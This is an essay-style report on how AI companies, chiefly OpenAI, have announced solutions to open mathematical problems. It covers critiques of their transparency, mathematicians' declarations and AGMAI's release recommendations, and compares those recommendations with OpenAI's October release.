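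These papers discuss 717 named open problems. They describe 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved, but Jin and colleagues didn't check the mathematics. Even if only 2% of those claims were wrong, that would be about ten false solutions in less than six months.

AI claims are also more visible, and so are their corrections. Few newspapers would report that a university press office had misdescribed a result in number theory.

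Some AI announcements are clearly worse in one respect than the press releases Sumner studied, which described papers that anyone could check. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. International Business Times reports that the company did not say which problems or when it would publish the results. For two weeks, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was exaggerating.

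### Mossel's argument that such claims can't be refuted

Mossel argues that even a published proof can leave outsiders in this position, if the claim is that an AI system reasoned its way to something new. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim is scientific only if evidence could refute it, and people can look for that evidence only if they can repeat the work.
2. The same proof is evidence of reasoning if the training data contain nothing like it, and of plagiarism if they contain a near-duplicate.
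3. Outsiders can't search the training data of the major commercial models.
4. They usually can't see the prompts or the failed attempts either, and they can't repeat the experiment because companies keep updating their models.
5. Claims that a model reasoned its way to a discovery are therefore not refutable, and so not scientific.

A claim that an AI made a discovery can be scientific even when the training data are hidden, since someone with access could check them. But outsiders have no good reason to accept the claim yet. People have refuted several such claims without access to the training data. Thomas Bloom needed only the published papers to show that GPT-5 hadn't solved ten open problems. Hidden data matter most when the suspected source was never public, as when Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his private programming sessions.

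The choice between reasoning and plagiarism is also too simple. A model may independently produce a proof that resembles one in its training data, as people sometimes do. A proof can also adapt a known method to a new question, as GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for Erdős problem 728 did. Researchers can test whether a model can reason, even without access to its training data, by asking questions whose answers nobody has published. The First Proof project does this, and Mossel himself suggests comparing how models do on older and newer knowledge. Such tests show what a model can do in general, but not how it reached a particular theorem.

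People can question a mathematician after a lecture, and most mathematicians aren't selling a product whose value depends on the answer. These differences weaken one possible defense of the companies, that human mathematicians don't publish their failed attempts or list everything they have read either.

Mossel also asks what the same researchers could have achieved without AI. He gives no example there, but a case he cites elsewhere, as a warning about claims of novelty, is relevant. In 2022, a DeepMind system called AlphaTensor reportedly discovered better ways to multiply tables of numbers. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer later showed that standard search methods could find some of the same algorithms. This weakens the claim that the discovery needed AI, though the algorithms are still correct.

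As a remedy, Mossel wants companies to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full transcript behind each discovery. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, but the leading companies are unlikely to give away their main products to support a mathematical result. Publishing transcripts is the most practical of his proposals. His list doesn't include failed attempts, although he complains that people rarely report them.

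### What mathematicians asked for

On 2 June 2026, 16 scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They object to companies announcing results on "market timelines", in press releases and blog posts and often without a paper. They ask mathematicians to disclose the AI tools and computing power they use, and to search for the sources of AI-generated ideas or state openly that they couldn't find them. Because mathematicians have no formal say in companies' decisions, the scholars' main request to companies is to meet the same standards when collaborating with mathematicians. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, whose web page lists 2,616 signatories.

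The Navier–Stokes announcement prompted a sharper response from 25 Fields Medal winners, who published a joint statement on 11 September. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the statement grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories regretted not having time to consult more widely. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, so in their view AI companies are pursuing a proxy reward. They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work.

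More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He wrote that mathematicians already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that they can work together to interpret the AI's proofs as well. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about understanding, but it doesn't excuse missing citations.

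OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, as its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains. AGMAI has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and takes no payment. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that confidentiality requirements are the only limits members have accepted on what they say in public. These could still prevent members from publishing something they learn about OpenAI's methods.

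AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) and wrote that a clear plurality of respondents supported them. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then sets out what companies should do if they continue. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. Most of the new rules are for proofs that nobody yet understands.

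### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. The table compares some of AGMAI's requests with what the company published. It is based mainly on accounts by International Business Times and Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Withheld |
| The prompts | Withheld |
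| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates of computing power, with an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | The number it tried, roughly 4,000 |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
| Formal proofs where possible, and a clear statement of what remains unchecked | Lean versions of some results, and a warning that others might contain errors |

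OpenAI adopted a good deal of this in a week, considering that no law required it. It also said it would keep funding workshops and conferences to help people understand the results. But it withheld the prompts, which outsiders need to judge how much the staff contributed. Mediafax reports that AGMAI said its involvement did not validate the results.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose reported 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The association correctly points out that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's opening request (AHM, 2026). But AGMAI also recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible after obtaining them, so keeping the manuscripts secret would have gone against that recommendation.

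On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It published the model's output for two of them but kept its Yang–Mills proof secret. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London three days later felt the AI labs weren't keeping their promises to be more transparent.

University mathematicians also announce AI results, and a department that rewards solved problems far more than clear explanations gives them a reason to oversell. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. The resulting report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends that academic incentives change as the relative value of different kinds of work changes.

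### Which past overclaims the rules would have prevented

Requiring companies to report failed attempts would have made the ten Astra results of August 2026 easier to judge, because OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. But such a rule mostly corrects a false impression of a system's ability. It wouldn't have stopped Sakana from publishing false speed-ups, because Sakana did report how many tasks it had tried.

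The cost rule has a loophole. AGMAI asks for the estimated cost of each released result, and OpenAI had already given a total for its ten August results. But including failed attempts can raise the cost per solution many times over, as the FrontierMath Erdős test showed, so a company could follow the rule exactly and publish only the smaller figure. OpenAI's average for October has the same problem if it covers only released results. Asking for the total cost of all attempts would close the loophole.

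The rules on the human role call for the prompts and an account of how the company came to use AI on each problem. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, a dated log of every prompt would have shown when OpenAI began and whether anyone on its staff had suggested using an outside force, but not whether Buckmaster's drafts had influenced the model's training.

AGMAI's rule on literature searches would have helped in more of the past cases than any other rule. Under it, companies should search for the ideas in a proof as well as the theorem, and cite earlier papers even if the model found the ideas independently. If OpenAI had followed the rule in August, it might well have credited the earlier papers that critics later identified. A thorough search would also have kept Kevin Barreto from announcing a solution to problem 333, which Erdős himself had already settled. In October 2025, GPT-5 had already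 done the search, and OpenAI needed only to attach the ten papers to the announcement. But no search is certain to find a remark like Christian Pommerenke's in 1961, so companies should also say where they looked.

For formal proofs, AGMAI asks for a file that lets the program Comparator check that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Such a file wouldn't have prevented the exaggeration about Erdős problem 124, because Aristotle had proved the easier version it was given. It also wouldn't have revealed the differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, because a proof can establish the right theorem with a different argument from the paper's.

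AGMAI suggests linking each passage of a paper to the matching code, which would make such differences easier to find. According to Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية*, OpenAI did not supply these links in October. The article also says that 42% of the published proofs had no Lean version, but Techno-Science gave 42% as the share of main results that had one, so it is unclear how much of the collection Lean has checked. Formalising the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew would almost certainly have exposed their sign error before publication.

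None of these rules directly governs what an executive posts or a press office writes. Weil misread a colleague's accurate post, and the claim that problems had seen "no progress" for a decade appeared in OpenAI's press release but not in its paper. A company could require someone who did the work to approve every public statement about it. That would take minutes and would probably have prevented the October 2025 overclaim.

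### The case for announcing early

Companies have good reasons to release results quickly. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI said the purpose of its October release was "to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". Someone who has spent a year on a problem benefits from learning immediately that it has been solved. Outsiders may also find mistakes that a company's staff missed, as they did with Sakana's kernels. Becoming certain of a result could take years, since journals are slow and a literature search has no definite end.

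OpenAI also explained why it announced its 100 results before publishing them. It said the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians, who had discussed how best to inform their colleagues so that the field could prepare. If a model really can solve problems that doctoral students have just begun to work on, the students are better off knowing.

But these are reasons to publish proofs early, and a company can do that without calling a problem "previously unsolved" before anyone has checked. It could post a proof on the day the model finishes it and add that nobody has searched the literature yet. If it announces a result without the proof, it gets the publicity while other mathematicians have nothing to check or build on. The September announcement was of limited use even as a warning to students, because it didn't tell them which problems to avoid.
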